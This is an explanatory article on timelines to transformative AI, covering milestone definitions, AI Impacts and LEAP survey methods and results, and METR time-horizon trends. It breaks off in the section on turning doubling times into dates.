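# Timelines to transformative AI and destabilising transitions short of catastrophe

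## What the forecasts predict and what counts as a destabilising transition

Transformative artificial intelligence (AI) is AI that changes society about as much as the agricultural or industrial revolution did. Estimates of when it will arrive, called timelines, come from surveys of AI researchers, forecasting platforms, trends in what AI systems can do and mathematical models of AI research. The estimated dates have moved a long way in a few years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the US research organisation RAND, reports a shift from the middle of the century towards the near term across several independent methods.

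If machines come to exceed people at most work, economies and governments will have to adjust, and they may not manage it in time. A destabilising transition is a period when AI-driven change outpaces institutions' ability to adjust and causes serious harm, but societies can still recover. Sarma and colleagues point out that systems well short of general intelligence could still be dangerous in cybersecurity, biology or persuasion, so instability might come years before any of the milestones that forecasters date. Transformative AI might also cause very little instability if it spread over half a century.

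### Defining AI by its effects

In 2016 Holden Karnofsky, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, defined transformative AI by how much it changes the world, regardless of how it works or whether it resembles a human mind. Nobody can observe a revolution large enough to qualify until it is well under way, so forecasters use substitutes that are easier to measure. Sarma and colleagues list two common ones, a tenfold acceleration of economic growth and the automation of a large share of intellectual work. The growth test is very demanding. World output grows at roughly 3% a year, which doubles it in about 23 years; at 30% a year it would double in under three.

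In *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2022), Ross Gruetzemacher and Jess Whittlestone found a single category too coarse and proposed three grades, based on how broad and how deep a practically irreversible change would be. Narrowly transformative AI would remake one domain, as nuclear weapons remade war. Transformative AI would change most important parts of life, as electricity did. Radically transformative AI would bring change on the scale of the agricultural and industrial revolutions, which is Karnofsky's threshold. A forecast of "transformative AI" that uses their grades may therefore refer to a much smaller event than Karnofsky had in mind.

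### Milestones defined by ability

Most forecasters predict when the first AI system with a particular ability will arrive, which is a narrower event than a social revolution. The least demanding such milestone in wide use is the Automated Coder, an AI good enough that a leading AI company would rather lose its human programmers than stop using AI for coding. AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), from the forecasting group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, compares two imagined versions of a present-day AI company, one with programmers but no AI and the other with the AI but no programmers. The milestone is reached if the second version works as fast as the first while using no more than 5% of its computing power on the AI coders. Because the programmers in this comparison work without AI, a company could pass the test and still benefit from keeping its programmers.

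AI research requires programming, but it also requires deciding which experiments are worth running and what the results mean, a skill that AI Futures Project calls research taste. A Superhuman AI Researcher is an Automated Coder with enough research taste that a company could rely on the AI alone and do as well as it would with human researchers who were all as good as the company's best and worked without AI. The AI must do this using 1% of the company's computing power.

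Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is roughly AI that matches skilled people at most intellectual work, but definitions vary so much that the term is of little use unless one is specified. OpenAI's charter defines it in terms of most economically valuable work. Metaculus, a platform that pools its users' predictions, has a four-part definition that 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises as both too strict and too loose. It requires general robotic skills, which many useful systems would lack, yet a system could meet it without being able to do most remote jobs or help automate science. AI Futures Project largely gives up the term in favour of a stricter one, top-human-expert-dominating AI. Such a system, given three months and the resources of a large technology company, could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States, though not necessarily all at the same time.

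The next two milestones come from surveys of AI researchers. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) defined high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) as unaided machines that can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers. An older survey used the same name for a much less demanding standard, machines that can do most professions as well as a typical person. Full automation of labour is reached when machines could be built to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people.

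An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so full automation ought to arrive at about the same time as HLMI. Yet researchers surveyed in 2023 put HLMI in 2047 and full automation in 2116, 69 years later. Sarma and colleagues say the gap exists because full automation requires economic deployment as well as ability, but the question was about machines that *could* be built. A better explanation may be that AI Impacts, for HLMI alone, told respondents to ignore tasks where being human is itself an advantage, such as serving on a jury. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents pictured a few jobs, such as the priesthood, staying human for good, or that they did not think the two questions through. A few such exceptions hardly explain so long a gap, and carelessness probably explains a good part of it.

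Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all intellectual tasks. AI Futures Project defines "much better" as a gap between the AI and the best human that is twice the gap between the best human and the median professional, with both gaps measured in standard deviations. If the best human is three standard deviations above the median, the AI must be six above the best human, or nine above the median, a level that about one person in nine billion billion would reach by chance. AI Impacts instead counted machines as vastly better than humans if they were vastly more capable *or* vastly cheaper, so machines of merely human quality at a tiny fraction of the cost would qualify.

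These milestones run only roughly from weakest to strongest. The AI Futures Project judges superintelligence by performance on remote work, whereas HLMI covers every task, including plumbing and surgery. A company could in principle have superintelligence without HLMI if it had no robot that could do plumbing.

In late 2026 AI was changing the work of AI researchers but had not reached even the Automated Coder milestone. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot by a non-profit that measures AI ability, randomly assigned people one of two Anthropic models and gave them eight hours to speed up a program that adapts a trained AI model to a new use. Those with the newer Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others did in eight with Opus 4.6. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, by Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), reports on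 a wider set of METR tests. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these tests showed some abilities still growing exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgement, and METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on actual tasks from the research group Epoch AI, and none met Epoch's standard for an employee. The *International AI Safety Report* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) calls this mixture of great strength and odd weakness "jagged".

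### Why dates for different milestones cannot be compared

Forecasts that give the same year can still disagree, because they may predict different milestones. In December 2025, Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 50% chance that the Automated Coder would arrive by mid-2032. Two months later, METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) gave around the same year for the automation of nearly all AI research and development, which includes much more than coding. Accepting both forecasts would mean expecting almost no time to pass between automated coding and automated research.

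Forecasts decades apart can also be compatible. Sarma and colleagues separate three moments: when a capable system first exists, probably inside the company that built it; when people widely use it; and when it affects productivity, employment or the balance of power between states. Computer scientists usually forecast the first system, and economists the effects. One may say "AGI by 2030" and the other "no major effect on jobs until 2045", and both may be right. American factories first adopted electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Software spreads faster than electric motors did (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months), so the delay for AI could be much shorter, although many people can use a tool before firms change how they work.

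The choice of definition also affects policy. In exercises RAND ran in 2024, participants recommended very different policies depending on how they defined AGI and how much warning they thought they had.

### How to read a forecast

A careful forecast spreads probability over a range of years, and any single date is a summary of it. Lifland's forecast of December 2025, which he has since moved earlier, has the usual shape. He gave the Automated Coder a 10% chance of arriving by mid-2027, 50% by mid-2032 and 90% by 2085. The median, mid-2032, is five years after the 10% date and more than fifty before the 90% date, so the distribution rises early and has a long tail. In AI Futures Project's model, the tail is long because growth in computing power and the research workforce slows over time. If the milestone does not arrive while both are growing fast, it could take a very long time.

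With a curve of this shape, the most likely year comes before the median, and confusing the two has caused much misunderstanding. The scenario *AI 2027* was named after a year its authors thought especially likely. At publication, though, Lifland's median for the scenario's main coding milestone was 2030, and his co-author Daniel Kokotajlo's was 2028. Early in 2026, news reports presented the group's newer dates as a retreat from a firm prediction of 2027. According to AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, those reports contained substantial errors.

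A median can also move later simply because time passes without the predicted event. Suppose there is still no Automated Coder by mid-2027. Lifland would have to drop the 10% probability he had placed before that date, and his new median would fall where his original cumulative probability reaches 55%, some time after mid-2032. By contrast, AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder from late 2029 to mid-2028 because of new evidence.

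Forecasters who use a model usually adjust its output. In the group's later 2026 update, the model's output with Brendan Halstead's settings was a 70% chance of the Automated Coder arriving by January 2030 and nearly 90% by January 2035. AI Futures Project reports that Halstead thought this too confident and lowered the figures to 60% and 80%. Most readers would call his timeline short, but it still includes a 20% chance that the milestone is not reached by January 2035.

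A group's median forecast is normally the middle answer, with half the members giving earlier dates and half later, so it doesn't show how unsure each member is. AI Impacts instead fitted a probability curve to each researcher's answers, averaged the curves, and took the year in which the average passed 50%.

The forecasts also depend on assumptions about disruption. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that scientific activity would continue "without major negative disruption". Since 2026 the AI Futures Project has forecast what would happen if development went as fast as is technically feasible, with no government slowing it. The group's earlier supplementary notes implied that its dates allowed for such slowdowns, but it admits that its forecasters had not thought much about the point and that some were already leaving slowdowns out. Its older and newer dates may therefore not be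 strictly comparable. These assumptions matter for the study of instability because they exclude events such as a war that cut off the supply of chips or a political revolt that halted the building of data centres. Such events would delay the milestones, so the actual dates are likely to be later than the forecasts.

### The boundary of a destabilising transition

No standard threshold separates a destabilising transition from ordinary disruption or from catastrophe. Three factors help to classify an event: how severe the harm is, how fast it comes and whether people can undo it.

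The organisers of the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, a 2022 exercise in which subject experts debated with superforecasters (people with proven records in forecasting contests), set a threshold for severity that can be used here. They defined a catastrophe as any event that kills more than 10% of the world's population within five years, which today would mean more than 800 million deaths. A slump in which AI put a quarter of a country's workers out of a job, about the American unemployment rate at the bottom of the Great Depression, would therefore count as a destabilising transition, but an engineered pandemic that killed one person in eight within two years would be too severe. The range between these examples is uncomfortably wide. The Second World War killed roughly 3% of the world's population, so a war of that size would not count as a catastrophe under the 10% rule, even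 though calling it a difficult transition would grossly understate the harm.

Whether a change counts as destabilising depends partly on how fast it happens compared with how fast institutions can respond. If AI took over most of a country's clerical work in three years, the change would count as destabilising, because retraining schemes and new welfare laws take longer than that to set up. If the same jobs disappeared over forty years, mostly as their holders retired, the economy would end up in much the same place, but schools and governments would have time to adapt, so the change would count as ordinary disruption.

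Reversibility is the hardest of the three to judge. A bank run started by AI-generated rumours could wreck savings and firms, but it would still count as a destabilising transition because governments know how to guarantee deposits and reopen banks, and output recovers. If a ruling faction used AI surveillance and automated policing to make its own removal impossible, the event would fall outside the category because it would be permanent, even if nobody died. AI Impacts drew a similar line when it asked researchers about the worst outcomes, grouping "permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity with extinction in one question. An event can therefore be too severe to count as a destabilising transition even if it kills far fewer than 10% of the population.

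The boundary between a destabilising transition and a catastrophe is a convention. An event that kills 9% of humanity does not differ in kind from one that kills 11%, and people living through a crisis often cannot tell whether they will recover from it. A destabilising transition may also become a catastrophe, and some writers argue that economic, political and military disruption worsen one another until the damage is no longer recoverable.

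## Surveys of AI researchers and forecasting panels

AI Impacts, a research group, has asked AI researchers nearly the same questions four times since 2016. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, repeatedly surveys one panel of experts and superforecasters. Both groups' surveys have produced dates around the middle of the century for machines that outperform people at most or all work, which is much later than the AI Futures Project expects. The difference comes partly from disagreement about AI and partly from how the organisers word their questions and combine the answers.

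### How AI Impacts gets from answers to a date

For its 2023 survey, AI Impacts looked for the contact details of everyone who had published in the previous year at five leading conferences (NeurIPS, ICML, ICLR, AAAI and IJCAI) or in a leading journal (JMLR). According to AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods, it wrote to around 20,000 people and 2,778 took part, a response rate of about 15%. The invitation described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", to reduce self-selection by people with strong views on AI risk. Respondents received about $50 each for a survey that took around 15 minutes. Each person saw a random selection of the questions, so 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 for full automation of labour.

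*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025), the published account of the surveys, describes two question formats, which AI Impacts assigned at random. Half of the respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 10%, a 50% and a 90% chance of HLMI, and the other half estimated the probability of HLMI within 10, 20 and 40 years. Both formats give three points on a curve of rising probability for each person, and because the assignment was random, the two halves should produce roughly the same curve.

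In the survey by Grace and colleagues, respondents who supplied years gave earlier forecasts than those who supplied probabilities. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski 2024), a reanalysis published by AI Impacts, reports the raw answers. The median respondent who supplied years put the 50% point 20 years away. Among those who supplied probabilities, the median answer for 20 years was only 30%, and it reached 50% at 40 years. After Grace and colleagues fitted curves to the answers, the two formats gave waits of 17 and 34 years, or 2040 and 2057 for the same event. People who see a list of years may take it as a hint about what range is reasonable and spread their probabilities across it. The published date of 2047 combines the two formats.

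The next step is to turn each person's three points into a full curve. AI Impacts uses the gamma distribution, a family of curves that start at zero today and can have a long tail to the right. Two numbers fix each curve, one for its shape and one for how far it stretches. If F(t) is the curve's probability that the milestone arrives within t years, and the respondent's answers are the pairs (t₁, p₁), (t₂, p₂) and (t₃, p₃), the software picks the two numbers that make this sum as small as possible:

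(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

For a respondent who gave the median answers for HLMI (10% within 5 years, 50% within 20, 90% within 50), a gamma curve can pass almost exactly through the first two points and reach about 88% at the third. Other answers fit badly, because a curve with two parameters cannot in general pass through three points. Adamczewski shows one respondent who gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve gives 99.98% for the same period.

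Finally, AI Impacts combines the curves by averaging everyone's probabilities for each future year. If three researchers put the chance of HLMI by 2047 at 95%, 45% and 10%, the mean is 50%, so 2047 becomes the group's date for a 50% chance, even though two of the three think HLMI by then is less likely than not. Averaging the years themselves would be useless because a few people give enormous numbers. Among respondents who gave years for full automation, the median wait for a 50% chance was 70 years and the mean was about 784,000.

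### The results from 2016 to 2024

AI Impacts has kept its wording almost constant, which makes the surveys comparable with one another even where the absolute dates are doubtful.

| Survey | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of full automation | Gap in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 |
| 2022 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 |
| 2023 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 |

A separate survey by Baobao Zhang and colleagues in late 2019 put human-level machine intelligence at 2060, so expert forecasts hardly changed for six years. The forecast then moved thirteen years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. ChatGPT and two widely publicised open letters about AI risk came out between those surveys. AI Impacts also enlarged its pool, from 738 respondents at two venues to 2,778 at six, but researchers from the four added venues held similar opinions to the rest, so the larger pool does not explain the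 shift.

AI Impacts also asks when particular tasks will become feasible, such as folding laundry or building a payment website. Across the 32 tasks in both surveys, the 50% dates came forward by an average of only one year, and 11 of the 32 moved later. Compared with 2016, 15 of 18 tasks had moved later. The date by which HLMI had a 10% chance came forward by two years, from 2029 to 2027. Researchers expected HLMI much sooner but had not changed their views much on the steps towards it, so the thirteen-year shift may reflect a change of mood as much as a recalculation.

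Grace and colleagues also asked the same researchers how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area had covered during their careers. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time to reach human level would be 19 years. That is fairly close to the 24 years from the direct HLMI question, and far from the 93 years for full automation.

AI Impacts surveyed researchers again in December 2024 but released the results only in September 2026. More than 1,000 researchers took part, and their median date for AI solving a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, was about 2054, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). OpenAI published a solution to one of those problems, on the equations of fluid flow, in the same month as the survey results.

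### Why tasks and occupations come out 70 years apart

AI Impacts randomly assigned respondents to the question about tasks or the one about occupations. The 69-year gap between the answers in the 2023 results must therefore come from the questions, not from differences between the two groups of people.

The possibility that people will always want a human to do some jobs is a poor explanation, because both questions, not only the one about HLMI, told respondents to ignore anything for which being human is an advantage in itself.

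Grace and colleagues say they do not know what causes the gap, but point to two differences in how the questions were presented. One is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume no major disruption to science. This would explain the gap only if researchers who did not see that instruction expected wars or collapses to set AI back by most of a century, which seems unlikely.

The order of the questions is a more plausible explanation for the later dates given for full automation. Respondents first dated the automation of four occupations (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named and dated an occupation they thought would be among the last to be automated. After that, they could hardly give an earlier date for all occupations. Respondents asked about HLMI did not do this exercise, and may have pictured a typical task when they read "every task". AI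 Impacts could test this explanation by asking a group to name and date the hardest task to automate before dating HLMI.

*High level machine intelligence and full automation of labor*, a post on the forum LessWrong, considers several possible explanations, finds none fully satisfying and suggests that more than one may apply. It also notes that the dates for full automation vary more than those for high-level machine intelligence. They moved 28 years later between 2016 and 2022, then 48 years earlier in a single year. Swings this large suggest that researchers do not have a settled view.

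The curve fitting makes the full-automation date even less reliable. Respondents who gave probabilities for full automation did so for 10, 20 and 50 years ahead, so the last year they covered in 2023 was 2073, for which their median answer was 10%. The headline date of 2116 is 43 years later, and about half of the curves used to calculate it are pure extrapolation at that point. The HLMI date of 2047 does not have this problem because it falls within the 40 years that AI Impacts asked about.

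### What a different analysis does to the same answers

Adamczewski reanalysed the 2023 data with four changes. He treated HLMI and full automation as two wordings of one question and pooled the answers, giving each wording equal weight. For each year, he took the median of the respondents' probabilities instead of the mean. He replaced the gamma distribution with curves that can pass through all three of a respondent's points. He also showed the range of opinion, which earlier charts had indicated only through a random sample of individual curves.

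The result is a 20% chance that machines could do all tasks or occupations by 2048, a 50% chance by 2073 and an 80% chance by 2103. AI Impacts had put the chance of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) at 50% by 2047. The same survey therefore supports either a 20% or a 50% chance by the late 2040s, depending on which questions an analyst includes and how the answers are combined.

The new curves correct the most obvious technical fault but hardly matter, because most of the gamma fits were acceptable and the bad ones had little effect on the total. The choice between mean and median matters a good deal, especially for the later dates. With means, the 80% date for full automation is 2843. For 2080 and 2100, respondents split into two groups, one giving full automation almost no chance and the other treating it as nearly certain. If more than a fifth of respondents give probabilities close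 to zero, the mean cannot reach 80% until some of their fitted curves rise, which may take centuries. The median is affected by the number of doubters but not by how extreme they are.

Neither method is clearly right, and Adamczewski rates his confidence in the median as very low. Some statisticians prefer the geometric mean of the odds, which gives more weight to extreme answers. If two people answer 1% and 10%, the ordinary mean is 5.5%. If the first person answers 0.1% instead, a tenfold change, the ordinary mean only falls to 5.05%, while the geometric method's result falls from 3.2% to 1.0%. The geometric method fails on this survey because many respondents answered 0% or 100%, and a single such answer makes the group's average 0% or 100% too.

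Pooling the two questions is the most debatable change. Adamczewski does it because people will quote one number anyway, and they tend to choose the earlier one. He checked 20 papers that cited the survey, and seven gave a date for either milestone. Six of those gave only the HLMI date, and one gave both. But equal weighting assumes that both questions measure opinion equally well. If the order of the questions made the full-automation answers later, those answers should get less weight, and the combined date should be earlier than 2073.

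Adamczewski's chart of the range of opinion is harder to dispute. A quarter of respondents gave less than a 1% chance by 2048, and another quarter gave more than 60%. The narrow bands on AI Impacts' own charts show how precisely the survey measures the average, but a casual reader could easily mistake them for agreement among respondents. Adamczewski concedes that a purist might call expert opinion on the subject undefined or unstable, because the answers depend so heavily on wording.

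### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute set up the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a panel of AI scientists, people in the industry, policy researchers, economists and superforecasters. A sample of the public also answers for comparison. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes monthly surveys about AI's future capabilities, adoption and effects. Surveying the same people over time lets the institute see who has changed their mind, which AI Impacts cannot do by comparing the averages of different samples.

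Some LEAP questions resolve against a public measurement, such as METR's estimate of the longest software task that an AI can complete. No such measurement exists for artificial general intelligence (AGI), so the question resolves by the panel's own judgement. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports on Wave 8, which ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. Panellists gave the probability that more than half of LEAP's members will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and the year they would expect this to happen if it does.

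To qualify, a system must be on the market. It must beat a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of the human labour. A footnote in the same article instead requires the system to be better than the *top* human on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and systems could meet the two standards years apart.

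Leaving the verdict to a vote spares the institute from ruling on a vague definition, but it means the panellists must predict what their colleagues will say and when. An AGI that a company kept for its own use would not count, nor would one on sale if half the panel still doubted that it was AGI, so the forecast date should fall some time after the system first exists.

The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the experts' median date was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100, with a slightly earlier conditional median of 2047. Quoting "AGI by 2050" as the panel's median leaves out the 20% chance that AGI does not arrive this century. Multiplying the experts' conditional figures by 80% gives a rough overall forecast of 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, passing 50% in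 the late 2050s.

Panel members expect AI to do software work long before that. The median expert gave an even chance that by 2030 a model would complete, with 80% reliability, software tasks that take a skilled person eight hours. The median superforecaster said 2028. They evidently see a large gap between doing a full day's programming and being better than most professionals in every desk job.

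Wave 8 also repeated a question from the panel's first survey, in the summer of 2025, about how important AI will be by 2040. The scale, devised by the statistician Nate Silver, runs up to 10. Level 8 is a "technology of the century" such as electricity, level 9 is a "technology of the millennium" such as agriculture, and level 10 is comparable to the rise of humans. Among members who answered both times, the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89. The superforecasters' most common choice rose from level 7 to level 8. Across both groups, 15% raised their forecast by more than a point and 11% lowered it by more than a point. The institute made this comparison only for AI's impact, so it doesn't show whether any members changed their AGI dates.

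On average, experts in Wave 8 gave a 24% chance to level 9 by 2040 and an 11% chance to level 10. This adds up to a 35% chance of AI at least as important as agriculture, which is close to the usual meaning of transformative AI. The same panel's AGI answers imply only about a 20% chance of AGI by 2039. The AGI figure may be lower because AI might transform society without meeting the AGI definition, and because the vote adds a delay. The averaging method may also contribute, since the impact figure is a mean, which a confident minority can pull upwards, whereas the AGI figures are medians.

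An earlier LEAP result shows a similar mismatch. *Introducing LEAP* reported that the average expert gave a 23% chance of "rapid" progress by 2030, a scenario in which AI outcompetes any human software engineer, writes prize-worthy novels and develops cures for cancer on its own. This is odd because it makes such a scenario more likely by 2030 than AGI is by 2039. A reader who checked the full report argued that the institute had misreported the answers to this question.

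### Why the groups disagree

People with a closer interest in AGI tend to give much earlier dates than either the researchers AI Impacts surveyed or the LEAP panel. The website AI Digest asked survey participants to forecast AI progress during 2025 and when HLMI would arrive. Half of them expected HLMI by 2030 and 90% by 2040, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, November 2026) gave the AI Futures Project's new view that a Superhuman AI Researcher would probably arrive during 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed development.

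| Group | When asked | Milestone | Forecast |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | HLMI | 50% by 2047 |
| Conference authors (Grace and colleagues) | October 2023 | Full automation of labour | 50% by 2116 |
| AI Digest participants (Epoch AI) | About the start of 2025 | HLMI | Half expect it by 2030 |
| LEAP experts (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by vote of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2050 |
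| LEAP superforecasters (Forecasting Research Institute) | April–May 2026 | AGI, by vote of the panel | 80% before 2100; if so, median 2047 |
| AI Futures Project (Lifland and colleagues) | November 2026 | Superhuman AI Researcher | Probably during 2027, without a deliberate slowdown |

Survey forecasts depend on who answers. Epoch AI describes the typical AI Digest participant as a junior AI professional of a kind common in the AI safety community, and three-quarters of the participants gave more than a 10% chance that HLMI would lead to extremely bad outcomes. People who expect AGI soon have more reason to enter a forecasting survey about it. Where researchers work may also affect their views. For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*, Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 and found that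 academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than staff at the leading AI companies. Company staff see unreleased models, but their employers gain from high expectations. Twenty-five interviews are too few to estimate by how many years the two groups' timelines differ.

Sarma and colleagues suspect that AI Impacts' surveys also attract researchers who are optimistic about their field, but AI Impacts' own checks only weakly support this. Most groups responded at similar rates. The most relevant exception suggests the opposite bias, since people who took their first degree in Asia responded at 84% of the average rate and expected HLMI sooner. A representative sample would therefore have given a slightly earlier date. Only about 10% of respondents said they were particularly interested in the social effects of smarter-than-human machines. When AI Impacts excluded everyone who had thought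 about the subject more than a little, the median estimate of the risk of human extinction or a similar outcome stayed the same. That test covered answers about risk, and the result might not hold for dates.

Definitions explain less of the spread than one might expect. LEAP's version of AGI excludes physical work and allows the machine to cost five times as much as a person, whereas HLMI covers every task and requires the machine to be cheaper. LEAP's milestone should therefore come first. LEAP's members also answered two and a half years later, after a great deal of progress, yet the overall probability they give passes 50% about a decade after the conference authors' date for HLMI. LEAP's requirements of market release and a majority vote could account for a few of those years. A Superhuman AI Researcher, however, is a narrower achievement than HLMI, and a person could consistently expect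 it in 2027 and HLMI much later if robots or the last few professions proved difficult.

The format of a question can affect forecasts as much as the choice of respondents. The conference authors' and AI Digest participants' forecasts for HLMI are about 17 years apart. AI Impacts found the same difference within one sample when it asked for probabilities instead of years. A gap of that size between two surveys with different formats is therefore poor evidence that their respondents disagree about timelines.

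The effect of effort on forecasts is harder to assess. AI Impacts' respondents spent 15 minutes on a long list of topics, and their median answers are round numbers such as 5, 20 and 50 years. Grace and colleagues warn that these respondents are experts in AI research and may have no particular skill at forecasting. LEAP's superforecasters do have that skill, yet their AGI date is only three years earlier than the experts'. LEAP's members may not spend long on each question either. Todd, who joined the panel in August 2025, calls his own forecasts there rushed. The AI Futures Project has put far more work into its dates, which are the earliest in the table, but people who already believe AGI is close are the most likely to spend years studying when it will come. Comparing these groups therefore cannot separate the effect of effort from the effect of selection.

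The age of a survey matters more each year. The conference authors answered in October 2023, before AI systems could carry out long programming tasks alone. Wave 8 of LEAP is much more recent, but it closed six months before Lifland and colleagues revised their forecast in response to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress at about twice the historical rate, with perhaps 80% of the speed-up due to AI. Before the revision, Daniel Kokotajlo, the member of the group with the shortest timelines, gave a Superhuman AI Researcher an even chance of arriving before 2029.

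New evidence of this kind may not bring the LEAP panel's forecasts much closer to those of the AI Futures Project. AI progressed rapidly in the nine months between Waves 1 and 8, but the experts' average forecast of AI's importance rose by a fifth of a point on a ten-point scale.

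## Extrapolating measured AI capability

Forecasters can measure what AI systems do, rather than survey what people believe about AI, and extend the trend to a level that would matter. They mostly use METR's time horizon, which is the length of task an AI can complete, and the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines dozens of tests into a single score.

### How METR measures a time horizon

A time horizon is the length of task that an AI completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is the time a skilled person needs, not the time the AI takes. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that AI agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish.

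*Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) introduced the method with 170 tasks, mostly in programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. One of the shortest, choosing which of four files is a shell script, takes a person three seconds. Fixing a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation takes nine minutes. Speeding up a program that tests trading strategies by a factor of 30, while keeping all its functions, takes eight hours. Software scores every task.

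METR paid professionals with about five years' experience on average to do the tasks, and timed each attempt. The original set drew on more than 800 attempts totalling 2,529 hours. A task's length is the geometric mean of the times of the successful attempts, which gives less weight to one very slow person than an ordinary average does. Each AI model then tried each task about eight times, and METR recorded how often it succeeded.

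Models succeed less often on longer tasks, and METR fits a logistic curve to each model's results to describe the decline. If t is the length of a task, h the model's 50% horizon and β the steepness of the curve, the estimated probability of success is

p = σ(β(log h − log t)) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the probability of success is one half whatever the value of β. For an 80% chance, (t/h)^β must equal one quarter, so the 80% horizon is h × 4^(−1/β). Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons. A factor of five means β is about 0.86. A model with a two-hour 50% horizon would then have an 80% chance of completing a 24-minute task, 64% for a one-hour task and 23% for an eight-hour task.

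These figures are averages, and results vary a lot between tasks of similar length. OpenAI's GPT-5 had a measured horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, METR found that it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

### The doubling time and the 2026 readings

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date. The points lay close to a straight line, so the horizon doubled at regular intervals. The doubling time was 207 days, or about seven months (95% confidence interval 166 to 240 days), and was almost the same for the 80% horizon. OpenAI's o3, the most capable model in the study, was well above the line, and Kwa and colleagues thought progress might have sped up in 2024.

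METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) enlarged the task set to 228 tasks. For models released since 2023, the time horizon doubled every 131 days on the new set and every 165 days on the old one. For models released since 2024, it doubled every 89 days on the new set and every 109 on the old. The change of tasks therefore explains some of the apparent acceleration. The new set lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper. METR thinks the new tasks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. But progress sped up on the old set too, since the doubling time there was 196 days over the whole period from 2019, longer than for recent models alone.

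The 2026 estimates are much higher and much less certain. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) puts the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. According to Metavert's *METR Benchmarking*, METR first published an estimate of about 14.5 hours, then lowered it in March after correcting a curve-fitting mistake. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, a more capable Anthropic model, with a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours and an 80% horizon of 3 hours 6 minutes.

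In November 2026, Kinniment and colleagues published METR's latest update, with far longer tasks. In *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, Faisal (2026) cites a report by The Information that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra can finish tasks that take a person about a working week. Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval | Source |
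|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 2019 | 2 seconds | | Kwa and colleagues |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6–6.9 minutes | METR |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 2025 | 1 hour | 32–106 minutes | METR |
| GPT-5 | 2025 | 3.6 hours | 2–8 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 2025 | 5.3 hours | 2.8–12.2 hours | METR |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2026 | About 12 hours | 5.3–66 hours | Cotra |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 2026 | At least 16 hours | | Metavert |
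| GPT-6 Astra | 2026 | About a working week | | Faisal |

### From a doubling time to a date

To get a date from the trend, a forecaster needs a starting horizon, a doubling time and a target. Kwa and colleagues chose a target of one working month, or about 167 hours. New employees often become useful after about that long. Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, had also argued that an AI able to outperform most experts given a month could write large applications, found companies and make scientific discoveries.

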